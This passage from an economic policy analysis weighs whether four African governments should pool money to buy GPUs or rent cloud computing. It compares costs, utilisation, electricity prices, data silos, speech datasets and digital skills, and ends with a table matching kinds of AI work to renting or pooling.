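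Most of the value probably comes from how people use the computing power. Hui seems to have thought so too, because her examples of African strength had little to do with who owns the chips. Tokede (2026) reports in *Luminate* that she praised Nigerian innovators who bring banking to rural communities and reduce crop losses. Besides Nigeria's action against Meta, she cited Kenyan court cases against global technology companies and Nigerian drivers who won recognition for Africa's first e-hailing union. A country can use regulators and courts to gain some control over foreign companies without buying GPUs.

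### Data, skills and electricity first

Palfrey wanted AI investment to bring the public measurable benefits, according to EconoTimes. A pool could meet its utilisation target without delivering them, since a GPU that spends a month training a model nobody uses counts as fully used. Nigeria's proposal starts with the machines, but if the four countries took his advice, they would choose the health or school service first and then work out how much computing it needs.

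Some services would need shared data before more computing power, because extra GPUs wouldn't help a model that needs records from two agencies that won't share them. Eleanya (2026), in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions*, argues that Nigeria's AI push could struggle from the start if government data stays siloed.

Muchai and colleagues found that about 150 hours of transcribed speech is nearly enough for speech recognition in a language. Even if recording and transcribing cost $100 per hour of speech, that would come to $15,000 a language, less than half the price of one GPU. The $16 million needed for 400 GPUs could instead pay for recordings in about a thousand languages, far more than the four countries have between them.

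Others would rather spend on phones or training. GSMA quotes an unnamed Nigerian startup that would prefer better phones, and financing to buy them, to more cloud computing. Fastagger, a Kenyan company, already builds models for cheap phones with weak connections. Such models suit crop diagnosis or record-keeping, but someone still has to train them on a larger machine first. According to a MacArthur strategy document cited by EconoTimes, only 7% of young Nigerians have the digital skills to take full part in the digital economy. Nigeria's 3MTT programme, which teaches AI among other subjects, took 30,000 fellows in its first phase.

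Electricity matters more for the whole economy than for the price of a GPU-hour. Using Chislett's figure of 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, cutting the price of power from 30 to 16 cents a kilowatt-hour would save about 35 cents an hour per GPU. Raising utilisation from 30% to 80% would save more than $3. A country with reliable power that wants cheaper computing should therefore look for users before it looks for cheaper power.

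Aminu Maida, who heads Nigeria's telecoms regulator, rejects waiting. He told an online forum that AI was already basic infrastructure, "just like roads, power and ports" (Olomu, 2025, *Nigeria rallies Africa to build local AI infrastructure*). He wanted computing, connectivity, power, skills and African data together. That is a sensible national aim, but a finance minister would still have to decide which to buy first.

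### Which course suits which work

The table applies the prices above to the jobs from earlier sections. It uses Lambda's $3.99 price for jobs that fit on a few servers and its cluster price for training a new model.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost of renting | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting one 14-billion-parameter model to African languages | 1,990 | $8,000 | Rent |
| Adapting four models, with experiments | 23,000 | $92,000 | Rent, or apply for free hours |
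| Training one new 8-billion-parameter model | 500,000 | $2.8–3.1 million | Rent |
| Training two or three such models every year | 1–1.5 million a year | $5.5–9.2 million a year | Pool, at one large site |
| Everyday research that keeps 100 GPUs 80% busy | 700,000 a year | $2.8 million a year | Pool, by job sharing |
| Work on patient or tax records | Varies | Privacy matters more | Build alone, starting with one server |

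Buying 400 GPUs for $16 million to train a single model makes little sense, since renting them for two months costs less than a fifth as much. Owning them costs $5.4 to $8 million a year, including running costs, so the pool would need two or three large training runs every year for four years to break even with renting. None of the four countries has announced a programme of that size.

The case for pooling is stronger for everyday research. Owning 100 GPUs costs $1.4 to $2 million a year, much less than renting them, if researchers keep them in use 80% of the time. One country may not have enough researchers to keep them that busy, but four together might. Researchers who can't pay a foreign company in dollars would benefit most.

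It is harder to say whether a popular public chatbot should run on owned or rented GPUs. The service for 10 million people described earlier needs about 130 GPUs, which would cost $1.8 to $2.6 million a year to own, or 20 to 30 cents per million tokens. Some American companies have charged less than 10 cents per million for open models of the same size, because they can fill their GPUs with other customers' work at quiet times. A government would pay the difference only if it wanted to keep the conversations in the country.

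The four countries could also combine pooling with renting. At $2.35 per GPU per hour, a one-year contract for 100 GPUs would cost about $2.1 million, or roughly $515,000 each in equal shares, if they could find a provider with GPUs to spare. They would need rules for dividing the time, but not for owning or selling a machine. They would have good reason to buy a cluster if their researchers kept the GPUs 80% busy, and could let the contract expire if use stayed at India's 38%.
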